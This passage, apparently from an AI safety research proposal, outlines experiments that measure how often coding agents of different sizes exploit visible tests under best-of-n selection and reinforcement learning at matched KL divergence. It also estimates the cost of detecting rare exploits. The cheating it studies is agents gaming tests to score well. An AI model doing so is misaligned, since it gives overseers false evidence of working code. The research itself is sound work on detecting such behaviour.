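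The simplest part of the experiment would use best-of-n sampling over complete sessions, with n fixed at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Comparing the model sizes would show how the exploit's frequency in the reference policy changes with capability and how much of that change remains after selection.

A second part would test the effect of better prediction separately. The smallest model would produce all the sessions, and each larger model would choose the session it expected to score highest without running the tests. The amplification ceiling would still be n, so a rise in exploits up to that ceiling would come only from better prediction.

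Reinforcement learning is the most important case, because a KL budget leaves so much room for exploits. The researchers would first train every model to imitate sessions from the smallest one, so that all the models started with nearly the same behaviour. They would then train each model on the visible tests and compare checkpoints at equal KL divergence from the smallest model, regardless of the number of training steps. A divergence of 3.6 nats per session would match best-of-100 sampling without ties. They would need to sum the divergence over all the agent's tokens in a session and check how closely each model imitated the smallest one before reinforcement learning began.

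If the larger models used more exploits at the same divergence, developers couldn't reuse one generation's KL budget for the next. If the rates were similar, the main danger would be the new exploits that come with a more capable reference policy, and developers could focus on measuring how often that policy cheats before they optimize it. The understanding score that Beigi and colleagues used would help explain either result by showing whether a model that didn't cheat knew how to.

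Rare exploits would make the experiment expensive. To be 95% confident that an exploit occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 sessions, researchers would need to run about 30,000 sessions without seeing one. Zhao and colleagues' runs cost about $19 each on average, so 30,000 would cost roughly $570,000 for each model. Short tasks would cost far less, and researchers can use the same large pool of sessions for every value of n.

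Even this experiment would leave out ordinary actions whose effects grow as the tools behind them improve. To test those, researchers would have to keep the agents' choices the same while upgrading the programs the agents call, and measure the resulting damage instead of counting exploits.
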